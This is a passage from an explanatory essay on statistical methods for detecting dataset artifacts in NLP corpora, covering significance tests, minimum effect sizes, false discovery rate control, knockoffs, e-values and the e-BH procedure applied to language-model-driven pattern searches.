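This is a problem for the paper's definition, which counts a feature as an artifact only if its share differs significantly from p₀. By that definition, the same habit is an artifact in a large dataset but not in a small one. Gardner and colleagues report that a random 24% of SNLI contains many fewer artifacts than the whole, and take this as support for their prediction that larger datasets are more likely to have artifacts. But the same workers wrote the subset and the rest of the dataset under the same instructions, so it would be more accurate to say that the larger dataset makes more of the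 biases detectable.

In the full dataset, with p₀ set to one third and a Bonferroni correction for 28,000 words, they found far more associations than a ranking by PMI would suggest. The words this test linked most strongly to the neutral label were "for" and "to", perhaps because workers often made a hypothesis neutral by adding a purpose or a destination. They counted a word twice if it occurred twice in an example, which repeats on a small scale the mistake in the chi-squared test. This probably matters little in SNLI, where sentences are short, but it could matter more in longer texts such as film reviews.

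*CKBP v2* (Fang, Do and colleagues, 2023) later applied the test to a dataset with unequal labels, a benchmark of statements about everyday events of which only about 22% were plausible. It set p₀ to each label's share of the whole benchmark and ignored words that occurred fewer than 20 times. With this p₀, the null hypothesis is that the word and the label are independent, so Kilgarriff's argument applies in full.

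Gardner and colleagues also tested whether models had learned these associations. They used ALBERT trained on SNLI and RoBERTa trained on RTE, a much smaller dataset for the same kind of task. They gave each model single words with no other text, and compared the 50 words with the highest z-statistics for each label with 50 words that had low ones. On SNLI, the high-scoring words raised the model's probability for their label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. On RTE, the difference for entailment was 2.2 points.

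This was early evidence that models respond to weak associations, not only to extreme ones like "nobody". However, the team acknowledges that the inputs were very unnatural, and a model that tends to predict contradiction when given only "nobody" may still handle whole sentences correctly. Words with high z-statistics also tend to be common, so the comparison was partly between common words and rarer ones.

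### "Amazing", "pizza" and "cat"

Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" may correlate with praise in a perfectly random sample of reviews, and that a system built only to sort reviews should use this correlation. They call the correlation misleading when the aim is to test whether a machine understands language. Their claim therefore depends partly on a dataset's purpose, and someone with a different purpose could reasonably reject it.

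Critics object that hardly any real text could meet this standard. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, considers a miniature language of reviews like "the pizza was delicious" and "the sushi wasn't disappointing". No part of a sentence predicts the rating only if reviewers like pizza and sushi equally, negation is equally common in good and bad reviews, and half of all reviews contain a negation. Together, the last two conditions mean that people praise food by saying it "wasn't disappointing" as often as by saying it "was delicious". Real reviews don't meet these conditions, and a larger vocabulary would add more.

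Editing a dataset until it meets the standard may not work either. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives an example with four training texts, in which "very good" and "not bad" are labeled positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are labeled negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can still learn that "very good" is always positive and get "not very good" wrong. One could also balance pairs of words, then triples, but balancing every combination would leave nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that models need defaults. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader who refused to assume this without further evidence would understand less.

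A narrower definition depends on whether changing the word would change the label. Suppose that both "pizza" and "amazing" are associated with good reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not. Eisenstein suggests concentrating on words like "pizza", which predict the label but do not affect it. A model that relies on such a word will fail wherever people's tastes differ, whereas reviewers are unlikely to use "amazing" as an insult.

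Joshi, Pan and He (2022) draw a similar distinction in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* using two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing a feature would change an example's label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would change that label to the first one. A film director's name scores low on both, so a model should ignore it. The word "not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, so a model must use it but not rely on it alone. When they removed information about features like "not" from a model's internal representations, its performance fell significantly, which is a good reason not to delete every flagged word.

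But the word "cat" in SNLI shows a gap in this definition. If the premise is about a dog running and the hypothesis says that a cat is running, changing "cat" to "dog" turns a contradiction into an entailment. The word therefore affects the label, as "amazing" does, but its association with contradiction comes largely from the workers' habit of contradicting premises about dogs with hypotheses about cats. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about negation.

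It is therefore better to define an artifact by its origin. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the term "sampling-induced" for correlations present in a dataset but not in the world it is meant to represent. The table compares the definitions on four associations. For the last one, Joshi and colleagues added two exclamation marks to MultiNLI examples so that 90% of the examples with the marks were neutral.

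| Association | Predicts the label | Created by data collection | Label usually stays the same if the feature changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "amazing" and a good review | Yes | No | No |
| "pizza" and a good review | Yes | No, if reviewers do like pizza | Yes |
| "cat" and contradiction in SNLI | Yes | Largely | No |
| "!!" and neutral in the altered MultiNLI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A significance test can fill in only the first column. The other two require knowing how people made the data and what the words mean. Some researchers nevertheless use the first column as their definition. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) call any dependence between a label and an attribute a spurious correlation or data artifact, and use later steps to determine which of these a model exploits. This definition is easy to automate because a program can calculate a dependence without determining how it arose.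 But it also means that ordinary sentiment words count as artifacts until a later test shows that the model does not use them as shortcuts.

### Testing against a minimum size

The problem of trivial associations has a fairly simple solution, which is to change the null hypothesis. Instead of testing whether an association is exactly zero, an auditor can state the smallest association that would matter and test whether the real one is larger. For the z-test, this means replacing p₀ with a higher share m:

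z = (p̂ − m) / √(m(1 − m) / n)

Suppose two labels are equally common and the auditor decides that a word matters only if more than 55% of its examples have the same label. The table shows typical z-statistics for the word with r = 0.1, whose true share is 52.6%, and for a word with r = 1/3, whose true share is 60%.

| Occurrences | 52.6% word, tested against 50% | 52.6% word, tested against 55% | 60% word, tested against 55% |
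|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 5.3 | −4.8 | 10.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 53 | −48 | 101 |

More data makes the slight bias look increasingly significant under the old null hypothesis. With the new one, more data makes it clearer that the slight bias is below the minimum, and the test still detects the stronger bias. This answers Kilgarriff's third step, because the new null hypothesis can be true.

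For a 2×2 table, one can do the same with the odds ratio by checking whether its whole confidence interval lies above the minimum. For negation and contradiction in MultiNLI, the odds ratio is 7.4, with a 95% interval of about 7.1 to 7.7 if the examples are independent. The association would therefore pass even with a minimum of 7.

Testing whether an odds ratio exceeds a set minimum is stricter than testing for independence and then discarding small estimates, which is closer to what Ravuru and Srivastava do. They require an association to be significant and its estimated odds ratio to reach a minimum, first in one part of the data and then in another. A rare feature might have an estimated odds ratio of 2.1 with a confidence interval from 1.1 to 4.0 in one part. It would pass a filter with a minimum of 2 there, because its odds ratio is significantly different from 1 and the estimate is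 above 2. But the true value could easily be 1.5, so the feature would fail a test of whether the odds ratio exceeds 2. With common features the two methods nearly always agree, because the intervals are narrow.

A minimum does not separate artifacts from other associations. "Amazing" would meet almost any minimum that "nobody" would meet, and someone would still have to find out why each association exists.

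Statistics can't supply the minimum either, because it depends on what the model is for and what would go wrong if it learned the association. Researchers do not agree on what counts as going wrong. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) surveyed how researchers justify calling a correlation spurious and found that very few rely on a formal causal definition. Most ask whether the correlation is relevant to the task, whether it holds in new data, whether a person would use it, or whether it is socially harmful. In one of their examples, a model meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to recognize a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image. A hospital that used the model only on its own patients might tolerate a weak link between marker and diagnosis, but a company selling the model to other hospitals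 should not.

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that more powerful models exploit smaller correlations. If so, a minimum effect size that was adequate for BERT may be too high for its successors. The result can also depend on the choice of measure, since an association with a large odds ratio may affect far fewer documents than one with a small odds ratio.

The minimum should therefore be chosen by whoever is responsible for how the model will be used, who may not be the person running the screen. They should take advice from people who know the task and from those whom the model's errors would harm. In a dataset of offensive comments, for example, the religious groups that the comments mention have good reason to want a much lower minimum for the names of their religions than for exclamation marks. The minimum should be chosen before anyone sees the results, because someone who has seen them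 could set it so that almost any pair falls above or below it.

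## Controlling the share of false findings

A minimum effect size keeps trivial associations out of the results, but among billions of tests some associations will look large by chance. Jiang and colleagues' screen covered 1.89 billion pairs, so a cut-off of p = 0.05 could let through about 95 million false findings. The Bonferroni correction lowers the cut-off to about 2.6×10⁻¹¹.

That cut-off affects some pairs much more than others. Suppose two features each occur in 20 of 10,000 documents and share ten of them. They pass easily, with an NPMI of about 0.8 and a p-value of about 10⁻²³. Two features that both occur in a single document and nowhere else fail, despite their NPMI of 1. The correction reduces detection most for common features with a moderate association. If two features each occur in 5% of the documents, they would share about 25 by chance. Sharing 34 would be significant in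 a single test, but passing the Bonferroni cut-off would take more than 50.

### Two error rates

Let R be the number of null hypotheses that a procedure rejects, and V the number of those that are actually true, which are the false findings. Then

family-wise error rate = P(V ≥ 1)

false discovery rate = E[V / R], with V / R counted as 0 when R = 0.

E stands for the average over all the datasets that the same process could have produced. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) introduced the second rate. Benjamini and Hochberg would have preferred to limit V / R in each dataset, but no procedure can do that, because if all the null hypotheses are true, a single rejection makes the share of false findings 100%.

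When all the null hypotheses are true, the false discovery rate (FDR) equals the family-wise error rate, because V / R is then either 0 or 1. Otherwise the FDR is never larger and can be much smaller. A screen that always reports 1,000 pairs, 20 of them false, has a family-wise error rate of 100% and an FDR of 2%.

Which rate to limit depends on the harm a false finding would do. The family-wise error rate is the right choice when one false finding would invalidate the overall conclusion. Benjamini and Hochberg give the example of comparing several new treatments with a standard one when doctors will adopt a single treatment. They recommend the FDR for screening, such as testing many chemicals as possible drugs. A few false leads do little harm in screening, but too many would burden the next stage of testing.

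Genome-wide scans limit the family-wise error rate, while the most popular software for gene expression data limits the FDR by default. The FDR is usually the better choice for a co-occurrence screen when a person will check the results. The family-wise error rate would be better if a company would withdraw a dataset over a single flagged pair.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

Benjamini and Hochberg also gave a simple way to keep the FDR at or below a chosen level q in a set of m tests:

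1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the i-th smallest with a limit of i × q / m.
3. Find the last p-value that is at or below its limit, and reject its null hypothesis and those of all smaller p-values.

The table applies this to ten p-values with q = 0.05. The last column gives the limits for a stricter version, the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Benjamini–Yekutieli limit |
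|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.035 | 0.0119 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |

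The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure rejects five null hypotheses because the fifth p-value is the last one below its limit. Bonferroni rejects two. Benjamini–Hochberg can reject a hypothesis even when its p-value exceeds its limit. For example, with two tests and p-values of 0.04 and 0.045, the smaller p-value exceeds its limit of 0.025, but the procedure rejects both hypotheses because the larger one is below its limit of 0.05.

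The limits come from an estimate of the share of false findings. With a cut-off of t, chance produces at most m × t false findings on average. Dividing this by the number of findings gives a cautious estimate of the share that are false. In the table, a cut-off of 0.021 gives an estimate of 0.21 / 5, or 4.2%, and a cut-off of 0.041 gives 0.41 / 6, or 6.8%. The procedure uses the cut-off that gives the most findings while keeping this estimate at or below q.

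Benjamini and Hochberg applied their procedure to a trial that compared two treatments for heart attacks in 421 patients. The trial's doctors had reported lower mortality with one treatment, based on a p-value of 0.0095, without correcting for the 14 other comparisons of the same kind. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure rejects four of the 15 null hypotheses, including the one for mortality, while the Bonferroni correction rejects only the other three.

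In a screen of 1.89 billion pairs, the cut-off rises with the number of pairs that pass, from about 2.6×10⁻⁸ if 1,000 pass to about 2.6×10⁻⁵ if a million do. Obvious pairs like "dog" and "pet" therefore make it easier for other pairs to pass.

### Dependence between tests

Bonferroni's guarantee holds no matter how the tests depend on one another. Benjamini and Hochberg's original proof assumes that the tests are independent, which is impossible in a screen where every latent is used in 61,520 tests.

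*The control of the false discovery rate in multiple testing under dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) proved that the procedure also works under a form of positive dependence. Roughly, a high test statistic for a true null hypothesis must never make high values for other hypotheses less likely. A screen of text can easily violate this condition. Few documents are in both English and Croatian, so a feature that happens to occur more often in Croatian documents will tend to occur less often in English ones.

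Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that dividing q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m controls the FDR under any other kind of dependence. The sum is 2.9 for ten tests and about 22 for 1.89 billion, where it would reduce a level of 5% to 0.23%. In the table, this correction rejects only one null hypothesis, fewer than Bonferroni, which also controls the FDR. In the large screen, it becomes more lenient than Bonferroni once at least 22 pairs pass.

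Many statisticians believed that the ordinary procedure needed no such correction for two-sided tests, which count both unusually high and unusually low values, if the test statistics are jointly normal. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, July 2026) gives a counterexample in which the FDR exceeds 1.04% at a nominal level of 1%. In this example, one hidden factor influences all the tests, and in rare cases it makes the true null hypotheses look false while weakening the real effects.

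Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, then showed that the guarantee fails at every level. The table shows how high Lei's constructions push the FDR, but the true worst case may be higher.

| Nominal FDR | Two-sided tests | One-sided tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 12.1% | 15.2% |
| 20% | 23.1% | 28.0% |

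The one-sided column is more relevant to a screen that looks only for features that occur together too often. These excesses are modest, and Wei (2026) proved in *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence* that, for small q, the FDR is at most of order q × log(1/q), however many tests there are. But these results assume normally distributed statistics, and counts of rare features are far from normal.

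A more practical problem is that the FDR is an average, and dependence between tests can make single datasets differ greatly from it. Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, using simulated and real biological data in which they made every null hypothesis true, for example by shuffling the labels. In simulated data and real DNA methylation data, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5% reported nothing in more than 95% of datasets, as it should, but in some of the rest it reported as many as 20% of all features. In data on about 65 metabolites, it sometimes reported about 85% of them.

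When features are strongly correlated, a search that controls the FDR at 5% can still return hundreds of findings that are all false. Kanduri and colleagues found that the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction made such cases rarer and less severe, but it also missed more real effects.

Even weak correlation between tests can make the share of false findings much more variable. Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, simulated 10,000 tests at a level of 10%, with 90% of the null hypotheses true. The share of false findings averaged 9% both when the tests were independent and when the typical correlation between them was 0.1, but its standard deviation rose from about 1 percentage point to about 5.

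Sun's explanation is that correlated noise can make the test statistics of many true null hypotheses more extreme, or less extreme, together. When they become more extreme, total findings usually rise along with false ones, so the errors partly cancel in the average. The theory covers weak correlation and screens that reject a sizeable fraction of their null hypotheses, so it does not cover a screen that reports a few thousand pairs out of 1.89 billion.

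### Estimating how many null hypotheses are true

With independent tests, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is stricter than necessary if some null hypotheses are false. The target is q, but the procedure keeps the FDR at or below π₀ × q, where π₀ is the share of null hypotheses that are true. John Storey's method estimates π₀ from the data and loosens the threshold accordingly, which allows more findings.

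The p-values of true null hypotheses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of real effects are mostly small. Large p-values therefore come mainly from true null hypotheses. If λ is a number such as 0.5, the estimate is

π₀ ≈ (number of p-values above λ) / (m × (1 − λ)).

Storey and Robert Tibshirani used this estimate to calculate a q-value for each finding, as *A statistical method for the conservative adjustment of false discovery rate (q-value)* explains. For a p-value p, it is approximately

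q-value = π₀ × m × p / (number of p-values at or below p).

The q-value of a p-value is the estimated share of false findings if that p-value is the cut-off. In the example with ten p-values, λ = 0.25 gives π₀ = 3 / 7.5 = 0.4. The sixth p-value, 0.041, then has a q-value of 2.7%, and the method gives six findings at a level of 5%. With λ = 0.5, π₀ is 0.2 and the method gives seven. Ten p-values are too few for a reliable estimate.

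Estimating π₀, the share of true null hypotheses, would help little in a co-occurrence screen, even though the screen produces many p-values. Two unrelated features that each occur in ten of 10,000 documents share no document about 99% of the time, and a one-sided test then gives a p-value of 1. With so many p-values of 1, the estimate of π₀ can exceed 1, and capping it at 1 gives the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

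Dependence between tests is also a bigger problem for the q-value method, because it can distort the estimate of π₀ as well as the p-values. Kim and van de Wiel (2008, *Effects of dependence in high-dimensional multiple testing problems*) simulated many patterns of correlation and found that the method did not adequately control the FDR.

### Pairs too rare to test

Rare features offer a safer way to gain power, because many pairs that include them could not pass however much they overlap. Suppose a feature occurs in only two of 10,000 documents. The strongest possible evidence for an association is a partner that occurs in exactly the same two. There are 49,995,000 ways to choose two documents from 10,000, so the p-value would be about 2×10⁻⁸. This is far above the Bonferroni cut-off of 2.6×10⁻¹¹, so no pair that includes this feature can pass. Two features that occur only in the same three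 documents have a p-value of about 6×10⁻¹², which passes.

Robert Tarone pointed out in 1990 that a correction for multiple tests can ignore such untestable hypotheses. Sugiyama and Borgwardt (2017), in *Finding Statistically Significant Interactions between Continuous Features*, describe the method, which for a screen of pairs amounts to the following steps:

1. For each pair, use the two features' document counts to calculate the smallest p-value the pair could have.
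2. Find the largest number k such that k pairs could each reach a p-value of 0.05 / k.
3. Test only those k pairs, with 0.05 / k as the cut-off.

For example, if 100 million of the 1.89 billion pairs could reach 5×10⁻¹⁰, that would be the new cut-off, about 19 times more lenient than Bonferroni's. The family-wise error rate is still at most 5%, because a pair that cannot pass the cut-off cannot become a false finding. The smallest possible p-value depends on how often each feature occurs, not on how often the two occur together, so the cut-off can be set without looking at the results.

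The smallest possible p-value for a pair depends on how common both features are. A feature found in three documents can have a p-value as low as 2.6×10⁻¹¹ only if its partner is found in three or four. If the partner is found in 1,000 documents, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, because three random documents will all contain the partner about once in 1,000 times.

Tarone's idea is even more useful for combinations of three or more features, where the number of hypotheses grows much faster. *Searching for significant patterns in stratified data* (Llinares-López, Papaxanthos and colleagues, 2015) uses it to search for such combinations and extends it to data divided into groups.

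The Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off determines which pairs are testable. If about 760 or more pairs pass the procedure, the cut-off is high enough that two features that occur in the same two documents can also pass. The p-value of 6×10⁻¹² for three shared documents assumes that the documents are independent. If they are copies of one page, they are closer to one observation than to three.

### Knockoffs

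Many latents are associated with a label only because they correlate with other latents that are associated with it. In SNLI, "nobody is" predicts contradiction, but it may add no information if we already know that "nobody" is present. The tests described so far would flag both. Knockoffs instead test the null hypothesis that a feature gives no information about the label once all the other features are known.

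Barber and Candès (2014), in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, developed the method for linear models. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, extended it to any relationship between features and label. This version, called model-X knockoffs, works as follows:

1. For each feature, generate an artificial copy, its knockoff, without using the labels. Swapping any features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs unchanged.
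2. Fit a model that predicts the label from the features and the knockoffs together.
3. For each feature, calculate W, the importance of the feature minus the importance of its knockoff.
4. Find the smallest threshold t for which (1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) is at most q, and select the features with W ≥ t.

If a feature adds no information, it is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it, so its W is equally likely to be negative or positive. The number of features with W below −t therefore estimates how many useless features have W above t. The method needs no p-values, and the FDR guarantee holds even if the features are correlated.

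The method's drawback is that the researcher must know the joint distribution of the features. This is often a reasonable requirement in genetics, because other studies have measured the same variants in many people. Candès and colleagues applied the method to data from a British study of Crohn's disease and found twice as many associations as the original analysis. The method may also suit text in principle, since anyone can collect large amounts of unlabelled text and use it to learn how features occur together.

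Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied model-X knockoffs to an SAE with 32,768 latents from layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The data were 4,096 sentences from SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation, used logistic regression, and set q to 0.1. The method selected 129 latents, about 25% of the 512, with a threshold of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 of the 512 had a W of −0.158 or lower, so the data contain a clear signal.

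The claim of a guaranteed FDR is much weaker. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a normal distribution, but SAE activations are zero most of the time and never negative. The latent with the third-highest W was active in only 5.2% of the sentences, while its knockoff would have taken a different value in every sentence, so the two were not interchangeable. When a latent and its knockoff are not interchangeable, a useless latent may not be as likely to beat its knockoff as to lose to it, and the true FDR could be above or below 10%. The knockoffs are also random, and Enkhbayar used only one seed, so it is unclear how many of the 129 latents another run would select.

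Some of the conclusions also go too far. Enkhbayar suggests that researchers could report that at most 10% of the 129 findings are false, but even a valid guarantee would limit only the average share of false findings over many datasets, not the share among these 129 latents. The paper describes the other 75% of the latents as noise or spurious correlations, but a latent can carry information that the test was too weak to detect. It also describes latents with a very negative W as misleading, although some useless features will score lower than their knockoffs by chance, and the method relies on this. The paper cites as evidence of a clear separation that the average absolute value of W was 5.4 times as large in the selected latents as in the others, but the latents were selected for having a high W, so a gap is expected.

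A co-occurrence screen has no labels, unlike Enkhbayar's study. One could treat each latent as the label and test it against the rest, but this would mean repeating the analysis 61,521 times. It would also require an estimate of how all the latents vary together, and 5,000 documents are too few for that without strong assumptions.

### Limits of an FDR guarantee

An FDR guarantee covers only false rejections of the stated null hypothesis. In the example of the prolific annotator, "nobody" and the missing full stop are associated, so reporting the pair is not an error. A list could have an FDR of 5% and contain no artifacts. If, as Kilgarriff argued, no two features of language are exactly independent, then every rejection of independence is correct and the FDR is zero for any list. The guarantee is informative if the null hypothesis is instead that the association is below a minimum size.

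The guarantee also does not show that a model uses a feature. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, selected latents with a measure of association and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, then switched them off one at a time. In an example they chose afterwards as an illustration, the prompt was "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the top-ranked latent hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the 23rd-ranked latent raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

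An average error rate also does not apply to each finding. *MultipleTesting.com*, a paper about a tool for correcting multiple tests, makes this point about genetic markers. The p-values of false findings are spread fairly evenly between zero and the cut-off, while those of strong associations are close to zero, so the findings just below the cut-off are the least reliable. The local false discovery rate, the probability that a particular null hypothesis is true given its p-value, would be more useful for following up a single pair, but it is difficult to estimate precisely.

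The false discovery rate (FDR) of a full list may not hold for the subset that a reader finds interesting. Suppose a screen reports 1,000 pairs at an FDR of 5%, of which 50 are false. A reader discards 900 obvious pairs, such as "dog" and "pet", and studies the other 100. Almost all the obvious pairs are real, so the remaining 100 may include nearly all the false ones, which would make about half of them false. Auditors look for surprising pairs, which are also the most likely to be coincidences.

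If the rule for discarding pairs does not depend on the co-occurrence counts, applying it before testing solves the problem. Jiang and colleagues' similarity filter compares only the latents' descriptions, so they could have removed similar pairs before testing and corrected for the number that remained. This would also have kept obvious pairs from loosening the cut-off for the others.

Some filters need the data, such as the one that removes latents that fire on the same tokens. For these, *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control* (2018) proposes Focused BH. This method divides the expected number of false findings by the number of findings left after filtering, and lowers the cut-off until the ratio is at most q. In the example, the ratio is 50 / 100, which is far too high, so the cut-off would have to be much lower. The guarantee requires certain conditions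 on the filter and on how the tests depend on one another.

Focused BH can use a filter without knowing how it works, but it must be able to rerun the filter at each cut-off. A person who picks interesting results from the list is not such a filter. If those picks then determine what to test next, the list of hypotheses is no longer fixed, and the analysis needs methods designed for that situation, such as e-values, which measure evidence in a way that stays valid when people decide as they go whether to continue.

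## Searches that choose their hypotheses as they go

The makers of a genotyping chip decide which variants it reads before a study begins, so geneticists know how many hypotheses they will test and can correct for that number. Jiang and colleagues' screen also has a fixed list, of 1.89 billion pairs. A language model that reads documents and proposes patterns has no such list, and neither does an analyst who looks at the results, changes a filter and runs the screen again.

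*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) explains that a researcher can try several reasonable ways of selecting the data, coding the variables and testing them, and report only the one that gives a significant result. The usual defence is preregistration, in which researchers commit to a hypothesis and an analysis before they collect data. Preregistration gives little protection if the material already exists, because the researchers may have looked at it first. The paper makes this point about studies that use a released language model, and it applies equally to a published corpus.

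### Testing a pattern on the data that suggested it

Suppose a dataset has 4,000 comments, and someone labelled each one "toxic" or "not toxic" by tossing a coin. Each of 200 words occurs in 20 comments, and no comment contains two of them. For any one word, the probability that at least 15 of its 20 comments are labelled toxic is about 2%. The probability that this happens for at least one of the 200 words is 98.5%.

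A language model that reads these comments might report that the ones mentioning "bicycle" are mostly toxic. If 16 of the 20 are, a test on the same comments gives a p-value of 0.006. But the model picked "bicycle" because of those 16 comments, and at least one word will have a result this strong in about 69% of such datasets. Someone who had tested all 200 words could multiply the p-value by 200 and see that the result isn't significant. The language model's p-value can't be corrected this way, because nobody knows how many other patterns the model would have reported if they had stood out instead.

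A test on 20 new comments that mention "bicycle" would be valid no matter how the model came up with the word. The statistician David Freedman demonstrated the same problem with regressions in 1983, as Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) recount in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. Freedman generated variables unrelated to an outcome, kept those that seemed to predict it, and ran a regression on the same data. The regression found significant relationships even though none existed.

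### E-values

E-values suit a search that uses its earlier results to decide what to test next. An e-value is a non-negative number calculated from the data, with an expected value of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Large values are evidence against the null hypothesis. One can think of an e-value as the payout from a one-pound bet against the null hypothesis, which makes no profit on average if the hypothesis is true. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability of an e-value of 20 or more is at most 1 in 20, since otherwise the expected value would exceed 1.

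Suppose someone collects new comments one at a time, each mentioning "bicycle". They start with 1 and multiply by 1.5 for each toxic comment and by 0.5 for each other comment. If the labels are coin tosses, each factor is 1 on average. After 20 comments, the result is 13.7 if 15 were toxic and 0.06 if 10 were.

Multiplication works because the second factor has an expected value of at most 1 whatever the first result was:

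E[e₁ × e₂] = E[e₁ × E[e₂ | first result]] ≤ E[e₁] ≤ 1

The person can therefore stop whenever they like, even if they stop because the result looks good. P-values do not have this property. Five p-values of 0.5 multiply to 0.03, though none of them is evidence against the null hypothesis. Someone who recalculates an ordinary p-value after every comment until it falls below 0.05 will eventually get such a value even if the null hypothesis is true.

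Multiplying two e-values requires the second to be valid given the first, which it usually isn't if both come from the same documents. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, point out that averaging e-values is always valid. But the average can't exceed the largest e-value, so averaging many weak results can't produce strong evidence.

A p-value can be converted into an e-value with the formula

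e = κ × p^(κ−1),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher chooses in advance. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5, and a p-value of 1 becomes 0.5.

Testing a pattern on the data that suggested it is invalid even with e-values. With 16 of the 20 comments toxic, "bicycle" would get an e-value of 41, but only because the model chose the word after reading those comments.

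### The e-BH procedure

Wang and Ramdas also adapted the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to e-values, calling their version e-BH. For K hypotheses and a target FDR of α, e-BH finds the largest k for which the k-th largest e-value is at least K / (α × k), and rejects the k null hypotheses with the largest e-values. With ten hypotheses and a target of 0.1, rejecting only one requires an e-value of at least 100, while rejecting four requires e-values of at least 25 each.

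This controls the FDR no matter how the e-values depend on one another. If the procedure reports R findings, each has an e-value of at least K / (α × R). Each false finding adds 1/R to the share of false findings, and 1/R is at most α × e / K, where e is that finding's e-value. There are at most K true null hypotheses, each with an expected e-value of at most 1, so the expected share of false findings is at most α. The proof only adds expected values, which is valid whether or not the e-values are independent. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), the guarantee also holds if researchers use the results so far to decide when to stop.

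The procedure also helps a reader who discards the obvious pairs from a list of findings. The reader may keep any subset, for any reason, if every pair in it has an e-value of at least K / (α × number kept), where K is still the original number of hypotheses.

This freedom requires much stronger evidence in a large screen. Keeping 100 of 1.89 billion pairs at an FDR of 5% would require an e-value of about 380 million for each. With κ = 0.5, that means a p-value below about 2×10⁻¹⁸. Setting κ to 0.04 relaxes this to 4×10⁻¹¹, which is still stricter than the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off of 2.6×10⁻⁹ for 100 findings. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that the true FDR of e-BH is often far below the target, so it misses real effects.

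### Language models that look for patterns

In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied e-BH to searches in which a language model generates hypotheses about patterns in other models' outputs. They confirmed, for example, that an image generator draws more orange cats when the prompt describes a gentle cat than when it describes an aggressive one.

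They first tried five search methods based on earlier work, none of which uses a statistical test. In the simplest, the investigating model asks the target model to describe its own behaviour. In the most elaborate, it sends batches of prompts, logs the answers and uses the log to plan the next batch. The methods' estimated FDRs ranged from about 0.4 to 1 when averaged over the tasks, and from 0.08 to 1 on single tasks. In one self-description, an image model listed complex patterns, such as mazes and Chinese characters, that it would often fail to mirror. When the team tested this claim, the model succeeded 99 times out of 100.

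The team then added e-BH. They used half of the queries for the search and the other half to test each proposed pattern with new outputs. This brought the FDR close to the target of 0.1, but true discoveries fell by 36% on average for the same total queries. The FDR was still 0.29 in one case, perhaps because some hypotheses were too loosely worded to verify.

Some of the loss probably comes from halving the search. This design also may not need e-BH. Each pattern gets its own new outputs, so the p-values should be independent once the search has chosen the patterns, and the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure should work. The team did not include that procedure in its comparison.

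### How DISCO works

To use e-BH, one must normally fix K before the search. With 900 queries in batches of 30, a search could test up to 30 patterns, so K would be 30 and a single finding would need an e-value of 300. If the search tested only 12 patterns, setting K to 12 would lower this to 120. Madras and colleagues' own method, DISCO, uses the number of patterns actually tested:

1. A language model chooses a pattern to test, which can be new or one that it has tested before.
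2. If the pattern is new, the system fixes the statistical test and the null hypothesis before it sees any outputs.
3. A separate call to a language model writes a batch of prompts, and the target model answers them.
4. The system calculates a p-value, converts it to an e-value and multiplies the pattern's running total by it.
5. It stops testing the pattern if the total reaches a maximum or after a set number of batches (50 and three in the main experiments).
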